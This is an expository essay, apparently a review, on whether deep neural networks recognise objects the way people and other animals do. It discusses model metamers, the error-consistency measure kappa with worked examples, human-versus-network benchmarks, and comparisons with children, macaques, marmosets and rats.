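*MAME* (2026) defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same to people as pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the colour receptors in the eye, so the brain cannot tell them apart.

An experimenter can make metamers for a network by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen layer responds almost exactly as it does to, say, a photograph of a dog. The later layers receive only that layer's output, so the network will label both images "dog". In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found that people often cannot recognise such images.

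This is strong evidence that the networks and people do not rely on the same features. If a layer represented the features that people use to recognise a dog, an image that produced the same activity in that layer as a picture of a dog should also have those features, and people should be able to see the dog. Prediction scores and RSA can miss the difference because researchers usually calculate them from photographs or realistic pictures. Two systems can agree closely on these and still disagree about the far larger number of unrealistic images.

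The metamers leave open how much the unfamiliar features matter when a network processes an ordinary photograph. A defender of the networks could go further and argue that the metamers reveal little about that processing, because they are far outside the training distribution. But a defender who argues this can claim only that the network's features and the brain's are correlated in photographs, not that they are the same.

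### The watch argument

Klein and colleagues think that perhaps the strongest argument for treating networks as models of human object recognition is that they can predict neural activity. The older models in Cadieu and colleagues' study did badly even though they were based on what scientists knew about the visual system. Deep networks also dominate Brain-Score, ahead of models that researchers designed by hand to reproduce the brain's mechanism. So a model with a high score has passed a test that many plausible models failed.

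The opposing argument, which Klein and colleagues take from earlier work, is that a digital watch can predict an analogue watch's reading very well without sharing any of its operating principles. The readings agree because both watches keep time. Activity in a brain and a network may likewise be correlated because both respond to the same pictures. People and networks also fail on different images, which would be surprising if they shared the whole mechanism from picture to answer.

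A digital watch has no wheels, but it can be used to predict the internal state of an analogue watch accurately. Anyone who knows the sizes of the analogue watch's gears can calculate the position of every wheel from the time on the digital one. This weakens the objection that the watch argument concerns only what the watches display, whereas neuroscientists predict activity inside the brain.

The argument is less clear about how the two watches differ. Philosophers call it "multiple realisation" when different materials perform the same function. A mechanical watch counts the swings of a balance wheel and moves its hands after a fixed number, while a digital watch counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal and changes its display after a fixed number. The watches work in the same way if they are described as devices that count regular oscillations, but not if they are described in terms of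 gears and circuits. A sundial also predicts the time on both watches, but does so without counting anything.

The difference in material between brains and computer chips does not rule out a shared mechanism. But a claim that they share a mechanism can be too general to be false. Every image classifier shares a mechanism with the brain if the mechanism is just "turning pictures into labels", and none does if it includes ions flowing through the membranes of neurons. A useful claim lies between these extremes, at what Marr called the algorithmic level. It should name the quantities that the system computes on the way to the answer, and predict what changing one of them will do. For example, speeding up the oscillator should make a mechanical or quartz watch run fast, but this prediction doesn't apply to a sundial, which has no oscillator.

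Philosophers disagree about whether current networks meet such a standard. Some think the networks are already similar enough to the visual system to explain its mechanism. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) argues that RSA cannot establish this, partly because researchers can choose between different measures of similarity.

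Others might reply that a system's representations consist only of the similarities between them, so two systems with the same matrix represent the pictures in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues point out that, even on this view, whether two systems match would still depend on the choice of pictures. The view would also count the shape system and the texture system in the four-picture example as the same, although their strategies share no features, and psychologists usually want to know about such differences.

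### Disturbing brains and networks in similar ways

Some recent studies test a proposed mechanism by disturbing it. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied transitive inference, such as working out that A is taller than C after learning that A is taller than B and B is taller than C. They distinguish two strategies. In the geometric one, experience gradually arranges the items in order in memory, and the solver answers with a single comparison of two positions. In the algebraic one, the solver reads the given statements and links them step by step.

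The two strategies should produce opposite patterns of error. Items that are far apart in a remembered order are easier to tell apart, so the geometric strategy should be more accurate for distant pairs. The algebraic strategy should be less accurate for these pairs because it needs more steps, each of which can go wrong. Russin and colleagues found that the 40 people they tested were more accurate on distant pairs when they had learned the order earlier, but less accurate when they had to use new statements. Small transformers and 15 of 18 large language models showed the same reversal.

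The team then disrupted each strategy in the networks and compared the effects with those of brain damage in earlier studies. To disrupt the geometric strategy, they removed the "rank direction", the consistent direction in which a network's internal activity for an item shifts as the item's rank rises. To disrupt the algebraic strategy, they switched off the attention heads that took the most information from the relevant statements, two in each small transformer and 32 in the language model Qwen3-32B.

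| Disturbance | Inferences from a learned order | Inferences from new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Networks without the rank direction | much less accurate | largely unaffected |
| Networks without the statement-reading heads | little or no change | much less accurate |
| Rodents with damage to the hippocampus | impaired | not compared |
| People with damage to the prefrontal cortex | not compared | impaired when the statements were in scrambled order |

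The first two rows are good evidence that the networks use separate mechanisms, because each disturbance spared what the other damaged. The evidence from brains is weaker because it covers only half of this pattern, and the two results come from different species and different tasks. Damage to a brain area could also make people worse at many difficult tasks, so a closer match would require testing the same patients on both kinds of inference.

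A drug study provides a more specific comparison because the drug improved performance. People who took midazolam, which temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning an order were later more accurate on pairs they had not seen together. When Russin and colleagues switched off the statement-reading heads while their networks learned a fixed order, the networks also became better at judging items that were not adjacent in it. The likely reason is that a learner who can reason from the statements has less need to store the order. A shared improvement is harder to explain as general damage, but the drug study had only 11 people in each group, and Russin's team knew its result before designing their own test.

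Training can also serve as the intervention. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) used a model to predict how activity in macaques' IT cortex changes after the animals learn to recognise objects.

In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) changed what networks learned to do and then compared their activity with recordings from macaques. They used a memory task in which two coloured items appear and vanish, a cue indicates one of them, and the subject reports its colour. People and monkeys sometimes report the colour of the wrong item, a mistake called a swap error. Networks trained in the usual way, to give the best possible answer, did not make swap errors, even when the team added noise or moved the items closer together than in training. The team therefore trained other networks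 to make swap errors about as often as the monkeys did.

The recordings came from an earlier study of two macaques. If we plot the activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, the points for the different colours of one item form a ring on a plane. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the planes for the two items were perpendicular before the cue and became parallel after it. The same happened in the networks trained to make swap errors. In networks trained for the best answer, the planes did not become fully parallel, and in a network trained by the new method but without swap errors, they aligned more slowly during the cue.

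The team did not train the networks on the recordings, so this agreement is better evidence of a shared mechanism than it would otherwise be. A further analysis suggested that swap errors in both the networks and the monkeys arose after the cue, from selecting the wrong item rather than from storing the colours in the wrong places.

These results call for caution because the networks learned from artificial responses, generated by a statistical model that the team had adjusted by hand to show typical human and animal errors. The comparison with the recordings also mostly tested whether the planes turned in the same general way, and many different networks might pass that test. A stricter test would be to check the networks' prediction that swap errors are more common on trials in which the two planes are already closer to parallel before the cue. Radmard and colleagues have not yet checked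 this in monkeys.

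## Whether people and vision models fail on the same images

If two equally accurate image classifiers use the same strategy, we would expect them to misclassify many of the same images. Researchers can check this by comparing the classifiers' answers, without recording from a brain or looking inside a network.

### Calculating error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the usual measure, error consistency (kappa), in *Beyond accuracy* to compare people with networks, and Mahale later used it to compare circuits. Two observers label the same images, and the researcher records only whether each answer is right. The observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong.

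Some agreement arises by chance. Two observers who rarely make mistakes will both be right about most images, whatever their strategies. If their errors are unrelated and their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected agreement is:

expected = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

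κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose observer A labels 90 of 100 images correctly and observer B labels 80 correctly. The expected agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If they agree on 84 images, kappa is 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. The table compares this case with three others that have the same accuracies.

| Case | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
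|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 74% | 0 |
| The example | 77 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 84% | 0.38 |
| Most agreement possible | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.62 |
| Least agreement possible | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 70% | −0.15 |

In the example, B also fails on seven of the ten images that A gets wrong, so a kappa of 0.38 can reflect many shared errors. B makes ten more mistakes than A, so A must be right on at least ten of the images that B gets wrong, and kappa cannot exceed 0.62. Two observers with very different accuracies therefore always have a low kappa. *Beyond accuracy* gives formulas for these limits, but later researchers have sometimes compared people and networks without accounting for them.

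Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer another way to interpret kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In their model, one observer copies whether the other was right or wrong on some images, and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of results copied, so it would be 0.4 if one observer copied 40% of the other's results.

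### Why the measure needs mistakes

If both observers are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, kappa is zero however well the other does. When both are nearly perfect, a single image can change kappa greatly. If two observers are both right on 96 images, both wrong on one, and only one of them is right on two others, kappa is 0.49. One more image that both get wrong raises it to 0.66. If they are instead both right on 49 images, both wrong on 49, and only one is right on two others, another shared error raises kappa only from 0.96 to 0.9604.

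Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in kappa by bootstrapping. They draw images at random from the ones they used, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, and recalculate kappa. After doing this thousands of times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Klein, Meyen and colleagues found in simulations that this range can be 0.2 wide even with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%. People and good networks label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, so most studies make the pictures harder.

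### The first comparisons

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Ten people saw line drawings, black silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two other people had seen ordinary photographs in an earlier experiment.

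On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The kappa between people and the network was also close to zero for line drawings. This matters because a line drawing of a cat has only one defensible answer, while a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin has two.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed with people more on silhouettes but less on ordinary photographs.

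In all three experiments with altered pictures, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, even when the networks' designs differed considerably. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that was modelled on the visual cortex, led the Brain-Score benchmark at the time. Its kappa with people was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's, and its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. So a network that predicts brain activity unusually well can still fail on many of the same images as an ordinary network.

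Differences in accuracy account for some of the gap. People labelled 75% of the silhouettes correctly and the networks 54%, which limits kappa to about 0.56 for a typical pair. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also concludes that such differences at least partly explain the low values in the earlier work. A fairer comparison needed networks that could classify unusual pictures as accurately as people can.

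### Larger networks

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks, some trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. They used 17 sets of pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with various kinds of noise and blur. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on distorted pictures, but no network agreed with people about which pictures were hard as much as people agreed with one another. The 17 sets became a benchmark called model-vs-human.

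The original results had no confidence intervals, so Klein, Meyen and colleagues calculated them. The gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks were too small to be reliable. Every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, any of the networks ranked second to tenth could have been second. The benchmark can therefore show that networks differ from people, but it is poorly suited to showing which of two networks with similar scores is more like people.

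More recent networks have narrowed the gap only a little. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, has a kappa of 0.26 with people on model-vs-human, compared with 0.43 between people. It is more accurate than people, at 80% compared with 72%. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced new distortions to challenge models trained on huge collections of web images. These models' kappas with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

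An average can also hide large differences among people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested ten people and 45 models on grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as parts of a whole. The average kappa between two people was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. So a network and a person with a kappa of 0.3 may be more alike than some pairs of people.

There is less evidence about vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests judgments about the appearance of materials, larger models generally agreed with people more closely than smaller ones. However, researchers can also calculate kappa from the answers themselves rather than from whether they are right, so agreement with people does not always mean that models make the same errors.

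*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on following paths in pictures and reporting a sequence of colours. Each model took the test three times, and its runs agreed on which pictures it got right with a kappa between 0.64 and 0.96. When two runs failed on the same picture, they often gave the same wrong sequence. The errors are therefore consistent enough to compare with people's, but this test compared each model only with itself.

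### Children and networks

Adults have had decades to learn how objects look in fog, in poor light or behind a dirty window. If people handle distorted pictures well only because of this experience, young children should do much worse and might make different mistakes. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks.

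The researchers presented the test to children as a training course for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide. A picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the child pointed to one of 16 symbols on a sheet. In one experiment, the researchers turned up to 35% of the pixels black or white and told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures.

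The youngest children made more mistakes than adults, even on clear pictures, but mainly in certain categories. They recognised 36% of the clocks, while adults recognised 97%, but they were nearly as good as adults with cars and aeroplanes. Noise reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in both groups.

On the noisy pictures, kappa averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. As the noise increased, people of all ages agreed more closely about which pictures were hard, while the networks did not come to agree much even with one another. The average for networks includes two that were much less accurate than people, so part of the gap may again reflect accuracy. Individual comparisons are also uncertain because each experiment had only three adults and some pairs of observers had as few as 20 pictures in common.

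Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images each kind of observer had seen. The most robust network, SWAG, had processed about 7.2 billion during training, counting repeats. Teenagers of 13 to 15 were about as accurate on distorted pictures after seeing about 779 million images, even if every eye movement counts as a new image. Children also dream and imagine, which might give them extra practice that this estimate leaves out. The figures make it less likely that people become this accurate the way these networks do, by learning from billions of pictures, but they don't show what strategy children use.

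### Pictures shown for a few milliseconds

Networks predict brain activity fairly well but make different mistakes from people. This may be because a network resembles the first, rapid wave of processing in the visual system, while slower processes, such as feedback from memory, then change people's answers. If so, people should make more network-like mistakes when they have less time. With extremely little time they would only be guessing, so their mistakes should match the networks' most closely at intermediate times.

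Klein, Brendel and Wichmann tested in 2026 whether eight people and ten networks fail on the same images. The networks ranged from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers and models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. One network, BagNet, processes only small patches of a picture and served as a check, since it should not behave like a person.

Each picture appeared for one of six durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds. A high-contrast noise pattern, called a mask, followed immediately to interrupt processing. People then had 800 milliseconds to touch one of eight symbols. Each person did this 5,760 times over two visits. The team repeated the experiment at the two longest durations and gave people more time to answer, to reduce careless mistakes.

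People gave half of their answers within 694 milliseconds of the picture appearing. When they only had to touch a highlighted symbol, they typically took 367 milliseconds, which leaves roughly 300 for recognising the object. Signals take about 100 of those to reach the inferior temporal cortex, so any slower processing would have had to finish in about 200 milliseconds.

The team used clear, noisy and blurred photographs. The networks were at least 98% accurate on the clear ones, which made kappa unreliable, so the main results come from the noisy and blurred ones.

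When people saw an image for 8.3 milliseconds, they were guessing, and their kappa with the networks was about zero. At 17 milliseconds, they were right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Consistency between people and networks then rose with viewing time instead of peaking early, but never exceeded about 0.4, the level found in earlier work. From 17 milliseconds onwards, people were more consistent with each other than with the networks. Apart from the networks that performed poorly on distorted images, no design or training method was clearly more human than the others.

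This is good evidence that slow processing doesn't cause the gap, but the test is weakest at the shortest durations. If a person is right 40% of the time and a network 85%, kappa cannot exceed 0.21, so the test could have missed a modest early peak. At the longest duration, people and the better networks were similarly accurate, which largely removes this problem, and the gap was still there. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann also accept that a mask cannot rule out all feedback in the brain. They suggest measuring brain waves or eye movements, which would reveal a decision before the person has time to touch the screen.

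### Bad labels and familiar pictures

While preparing the experiment, the team found mistakes in the labels of the earlier pictures. People had misclassified 788 of the 3,259 undistorted photographs at least once, and at least 74 of those 788 had ambiguous or otherwise faulty labels. Such labels alone could create a gap between people and networks, because everyone who recognises the object correctly will be marked wrong, while a network that learned the faulty label in training will be marked right.

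Klein, Brendel and Wichmann removed the faulty pictures from the data for the 2021 benchmark and recalculated the consistency between people. It fell from 0.43 to 0.40, a small drop compared with the variation between pairs of people. Faulty labels therefore explain little of the agreement among people.

The earlier pictures had another weakness, because they came from the set that many of the networks had trained on. This made a large difference on clear photographs, where ResNet-50 and a transformer trained with CLIP had a kappa of 0.67 with each other on new photographs but 0.0 on photographs from the training set. The source made almost no difference on noisy or blurred photographs, so this objection applies only to results on clear ones. A kappa measured on one set of pictures may not apply to another.

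### Which wrong answer they give

Kappa treats all wrong answers as equal, so if a person calls a bear a dog and a network calls it an oven, they count as agreeing. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared the wrong answers themselves, using about 83,000 human trials with 12 kinds of distortion.

The researchers looked for confusions that are more common in one direction than the other. A network might label 20% of bears as dogs but only 6% of dogs as bears, a difference of 14 percentage points. They measured breadth, the number of category pairs with any such difference, and strength, the average size of the difference in those pairs. The 16 categories form 120 pairs.

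| Observers | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% of pairs | 4.2 points |
| All networks | 54% of pairs | 14.1 points |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% of pairs | 3.0 points |
| Networks trained on several kinds of noise | 58% of pairs | 2.5 points |

People had slight biases between many pairs of categories, while the networks had strong biases between fewer pairs and tended to give the same few answers when they failed. These wrong answers varied more from one distortion to another than people's did. Training the networks on distorted pictures weakened their biases but did not spread them across as many pairs as in people.

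Three ordinary networks had more lopsided errors than people, although their accuracy was not significantly different. Caglar and colleagues also examined modern networks that rank among the most humanlike on error consistency. When results were pooled across the strengths of each distortion, people showed biases in 92% of pairs, but these networks did so in only 50%. A network can therefore fail on relatively many of the same images as people and still make different mistakes.

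The results for strength are more convincing than those for breadth. Breadth counts any difference between the two directions, however small, so it tends to increase with the number of trials. Pooling several people could also increase breadth by combining their separate biases. Each person did have lower breadth than the group, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of trials. But pooling cannot explain the difference in strength, because every person's average strength was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, far below the 12.1 to 15.4 points for ordinary networks and those trained on distorted pictures in the main comparison.

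### From errors to strategies

Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. They are not sufficient because almost any observer will get some pictures wrong, such as those where the object is tiny or half-hidden. Suppose half of the pictures are easy and half are hard. Two observers with unrelated strategies each get 95% of the easy pictures and 45% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Each has an overall accuracy of 70%, so the expected agreement is 58%. But they will be both right or both wrong on 70.5% of the pictures, which gives a kappa of 0.30.

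This is about as high as the kappas between good networks and people. The model-vs-human benchmark reduces the problem by calculating kappa separately for each distortion strength and then averaging, but some pictures are still harder than others at the same strength. The experiments have not removed this objection, so a moderate kappa is poor evidence that a network and a person share a strategy.

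Two people could use the same strategy and still fail on different pictures because their attention wandered at different moments, so a shared strategy doesn't necessarily produce shared errors. But such lapses cannot easily explain why people agree more with each other than with networks, because they affect both people in a human pair, while a standard classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time. If a network used people's strategy and had similar accuracy, its kappa with a person should be at least as high as the kappa between two people.

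Two observers may also process images in the same way but know different things. A four-year-old who has never learned to recognise a clock will fail on clocks even if she processes pictures as an adult does. Researchers reduce this problem by using common objects and familiar categories, but they cannot give a network all the experience a person gains in childhood.

The choice of pictures can also create a difference between people and models. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) discusses an experiment that cropped or reduced photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. The last small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but machines' by only 14. The experimenters concluded that people use features that the machines lack. When other researchers chose the crops by a network's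 performance instead, the network's accuracy dropped sharply and people's did not. Huber and colleagues also chose their pictures by human performance. To avoid frustrating the children, they used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, which could have made the networks look less human.

The best-tested objection is that a network receives every pixel exactly, while the eye blurs fine detail and the early visual system loses more of it, especially when a picture appears only briefly. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the benchmark's pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer, which they did not retrain. They then compared its answers with those of people who had seen the pictures unblurred.

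| Observer | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| Other people | 0.43 | 72% |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap. It also helped most of the other networks tested, although too much blur reduced agreement again. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to fine detail worked about as well as the best blur, which supports the explanation based on eyesight.

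The result also changes the interpretation of Imagen, which makes pictures from text and previously had the highest kappa. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, and shrinking OpenCLIP's input to the same size raised OpenCLIP's kappa above Imagen's. The small input may therefore explain why Imagen seemed more human, which other researchers had suggested came from learning to generate pictures.

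Some of the improvement in agreement with people could come from accuracy, since blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level. But Imagen was almost as close to human accuracy and agreed with people less, so matching accuracy is not enough. Much of what looked like a different way of recognising objects came from giving the network detail that people could not see, which makes Firestone's advice to put human-like limits on the machine useful here.

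However, eyesight probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the brief-presentation experiment, blurring removed fine detail from the pictures for both people and networks, and people still agreed with each other more than with any of the ten networks.

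## What monkeys, rats and other animals add to the comparison

People agree with one another about which pictures are hard more than they agree with networks, but comparing people with networks cannot show why. The cause could be people's primate eyes and brains, or their language, culture and years of experience with real objects. Monkeys help to separate these causes because they have much of the same visual anatomy but no language. If monkeys find the same pictures hard as people do, the agreement does not depend on language. If monkeys behave like networks on some task and people do not, language and culture become more likely explanations.

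The separation isn't perfect, because monkeys share visual experience as well as anatomy with people. Both see solid objects from changing angles throughout their lives, while most image classifiers have learned only from still photographs.

### The pictures that macaques find hard

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, compared people, macaques and networks on 24 kinds of object. They drew each object by computer at a random size, position and angle, and placed it on an unrelated background. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, then two objects appeared, and the observer chose the one that had been in the picture. Online, 1,472 people completed about 930,000 trials, and five macaques completed about 840,000 on touchscreens. The macaques worked mostly in their home cages and earned a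 drop of juice for each right answer.

With so many trials, the team could estimate how hard each picture was, and compare these difficulties by correlation instead of using kappa. Noise lowers any such correlation, so they corrected for it:

consistency = *r*(monkeys, people) / √(*r*(monkeys, monkeys) × *r*(people, people))

Here *r*(monkeys, monkeys) is the correlation between two random halves of the monkeys' trials, and *r*(people, people) is the same for people. If the halves correlate at 0.8 in both species, and monkeys correlate with people at 0.6, the consistency is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the monkeys match people as closely as the noise allows.

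The table shows how well each group matched the pooled results of the 1,472 people. For the last two rows, the team subtracted each object's average difficulty, so that a picture of a camel does not count as hard just because camels are hard on average.

| Pattern compared | Five other people | Macaques | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of each object | 0.97 | 0.90 | close to macaques or better |
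| Difficulty of each pair of objects | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Difficulty of each picture | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 at best |
| Difficulty of each picture with each wrong alternative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 at best |

Networks confuse the same kinds of object as primates do. People, macaques and networks all tend to mix up camels and dogs, for example. The networks differ from primates only on individual pictures, such as one where the camel is small, turned away or in front of a confusing background. A study that averages over many pictures of each object would miss this difference.

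The team tried several ways to make the best network more like people, including giving it pictures that were sharper in the centre than at the edges, as they are for the eye, and training it on millions of computer-drawn pictures. None made a significant difference. Among networks of different designs, the more accurate ones matched people better on individual pictures, so in 2018 it was reasonable to hope that improving accuracy would close the gap. The later results on error consistency have not supported that hope.

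Rajalingham and colleagues also found that networks with very dissimilar designs differed from people in much the same way, sharing about 70% of the variation that was not noise. The monkeys' differences from people shared 39% of their variation with those of the best network, but only 17% on the pictures that people found hardest. Macaques are closer to people than the networks are, but they differ from people partly in the same direction as the networks.

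### A much smaller monkey

Marmosets weigh about 350 grams and have brains of about 8 grams, compared with 1,500 grams in people. Kell, Bokor and colleagues (2022), in *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior*, tested five of them on 400 of the same pictures, which showed four kinds of object. The marmosets chose the right object in 80% of trials and people in 94%. A simple classifier that used the raw pixels performed close to chance.

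The team also compared how difficult individual pictures were for marmosets, macaques and people, again correcting for noise. The correlation between marmosets and people was 0.73, slightly lower than the 0.77 between macaques and people. It was 0.80 between marmosets and macaques, and averaged 0.88 between pairs of people.

Shared difficulty is weak evidence of a shared strategy if some pictures are hard for everyone. The same objection applies to kappa. Kell and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, which was about as accurate as the marmosets. If the pictures alone determined the errors, AlexNet should have matched people as well as the marmosets did, but its correlation with them was only 0.52. This answers the objection well, although AlexNet dates from 2012 and a newer network would be a harder test.

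The monkeys' results rule out some explanations of the gap between people and networks. Neither language nor a large brain can be necessary for most of the human pattern, since two species without either show much of it. The remaining explanation is some combination of the primate visual system and the experience of living with objects.

### Why a rat's success can mislead

Rats can learn to tell objects apart and recognise them at new sizes and angles, which led some researchers to propose them as substitutes for monkeys in the study of high-level vision. In one influential experiment, rats learned to distinguish two computer-drawn objects on a black background and then saw them in new combinations of size and angle. Kell and colleagues gave marmosets the same test. The marmosets were right 93% of the time and the rats 71%. New sizes and angles hardly affected the marmosets' accuracy but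 greatly reduced the rats'.

The team then found that a classifier that only added up weighted pixel values scored 97.5%, so the test that had seemed to demonstrate advanced object recognition in rats required almost no visual processing.

Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, turned this kind of check into a general method. They took a network trained on photographs, cut it off after a given layer and attached a simple classifier. They trained the classifier on the pictures the rats had learned from and tested it on the new ones. They repeated this for every layer to find the least processing that was enough for the task. The first layer was enough for the two objects, and the middle layers were enough for a harder task in which rats sorted short videos of natural scenes.

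They also reanalysed an experiment in which rats had to pick out one object from 11 others. Some rats beat chance on all 11 and others failed on the most similar ones, so the original researchers concluded that the better rats processed shape in a more advanced way. But the network's first layer accounted for about 85% of the variation in performance in both groups, so the better rats may have used the same simple features and weighted them differently.

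A layer can be enough for a task without matching what the animal does. On the two objects, the first layer generalised almost perfectly, but it explained only 35–50% of the variation in which views the rats found hard, while later layers explained over 80%. If the rats had used the pixels as well as the simple classifier did, they would also have scored far more than 71%. These results show that the tests did not require advanced vision, but rats may still have it.

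To find out what rats use, an experimenter needs pictures on which simple and advanced processing give different results. Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) used a network to choose such pictures in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*. Their 11 rats and 45 people learned to pick a concave object with three aligned spheres over a convex one with unaligned spheres. The network's early layers did well and its late layers badly on some pairs of pictures, and the reverse was true on others.

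Rats were right on 65% of the pairs that favoured early layers and 56% of those that favoured late layers, whereas people did better on the late-layer pairs. Over all 287 pairs, the performance of rats and people correlated at only 0.18, although the noise in the data would have allowed a correlation of about 0.60. The rats did better when the wrong object was brighter than the right one, as it had been in their first training pair. Brightness and pixel similarity each partly predicted which pairs the rats found hard.

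Schnell and colleagues have good evidence that rats and people solved this task differently, but less evidence of how the rats solved it. All the network's layers together explained only 10% of the variation in the rats' performance. The correlation of 0.18 can't be compared directly with the 0.77 for macaques because the tasks were different. Still, being able to recognise objects does not seem to guarantee that a mammal will agree with people.

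### Categories that need more than vision

The task of recognising a camel is easy to define without words. People also sort objects using what they know, and monkeys might differ from people in this. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges*, trained three macaques on more than ten such rules, over about 315,000 trials. In each task, a monkey saw pictures from two categories, learned from feedback which response each picture required, and then saw new pictures. The rules included separating living from non-living things, large from small objects, indoor from outdoor scenes, and things related to fire from things related to water.

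According to Wang, the monkeys learned common categories in two or three days and applied them to new pictures, including kinds of object that had not appeared in training. Control tests made it unlikely that they had memorised the pictures or relied on a single cue, such as colour or fur texture. The experimenters also tested groupings in which they had assigned pictures or kinds of object to the two groups at random. The monkeys learned these more slowly and generalised poorly. The feedback was equally consistent, so the difference must come from how well the categories fit the monkeys' vision.

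The monkeys failed to generalise a rule that separated objects from Eastern and Western cultures, although people generalised it well. The monkeys may have failed because the rule depends on cultural knowledge that vision cannot supply. But laboratory monkeys have also seen few such objects, and Wang leaves open whether monkeys with richer experience would learn the rule.

Zhang and colleagues then placed monkeys, people and a range of networks on one map according to their performance on all the tasks. Monkeys were closest to networks trained on images alone, and people to networks trained to match images with language. This fits the earlier finding that some of the ways macaques differ from people make them more like networks, since the networks in that study had learned from images and category labels, without captions.

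The map does not establish that language changes how people see, because a person who knows that an object is Japanese can use that knowledge to choose a response even if the object looks the same to her as it does to a monkey. The positions on the map also depend on the tasks, and tasks with more cultural rules would probably move people further from the monkeys. Networks trained with language have often also learned from different pictures than networks trained without it, so a fair test would compare networks trained on the same pictures with and without captions.

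A reviewer whose comments appeared with Zhang and colleagues' paper noted that monkeys and people may have applied different rules even where both succeeded. In reply, the team plans to check whether people are slower on the pictures that monkeys consistently got wrong. They also plan to test whether the random groupings are hard for the networks too.

An earlier experiment suggests that names matter. In *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017) showed macaques and students four pictures at a time, one from each of four categories, which they had to touch in a fixed category order. Random touching would succeed less than 5% of the time. One version used photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people. The other used pieces of paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh, too small to show what the painting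 was about.

Both species did far better than chance on both versions, and people resembled monkeys more on the paintings. Altschul and colleagues propose that the two species share a way of classifying pictures, which people fall back on when they have no ready names for the categories. Alternatively, the paintings could be harder for people, which would bring their scores closer to the monkeys' without any change of strategy.

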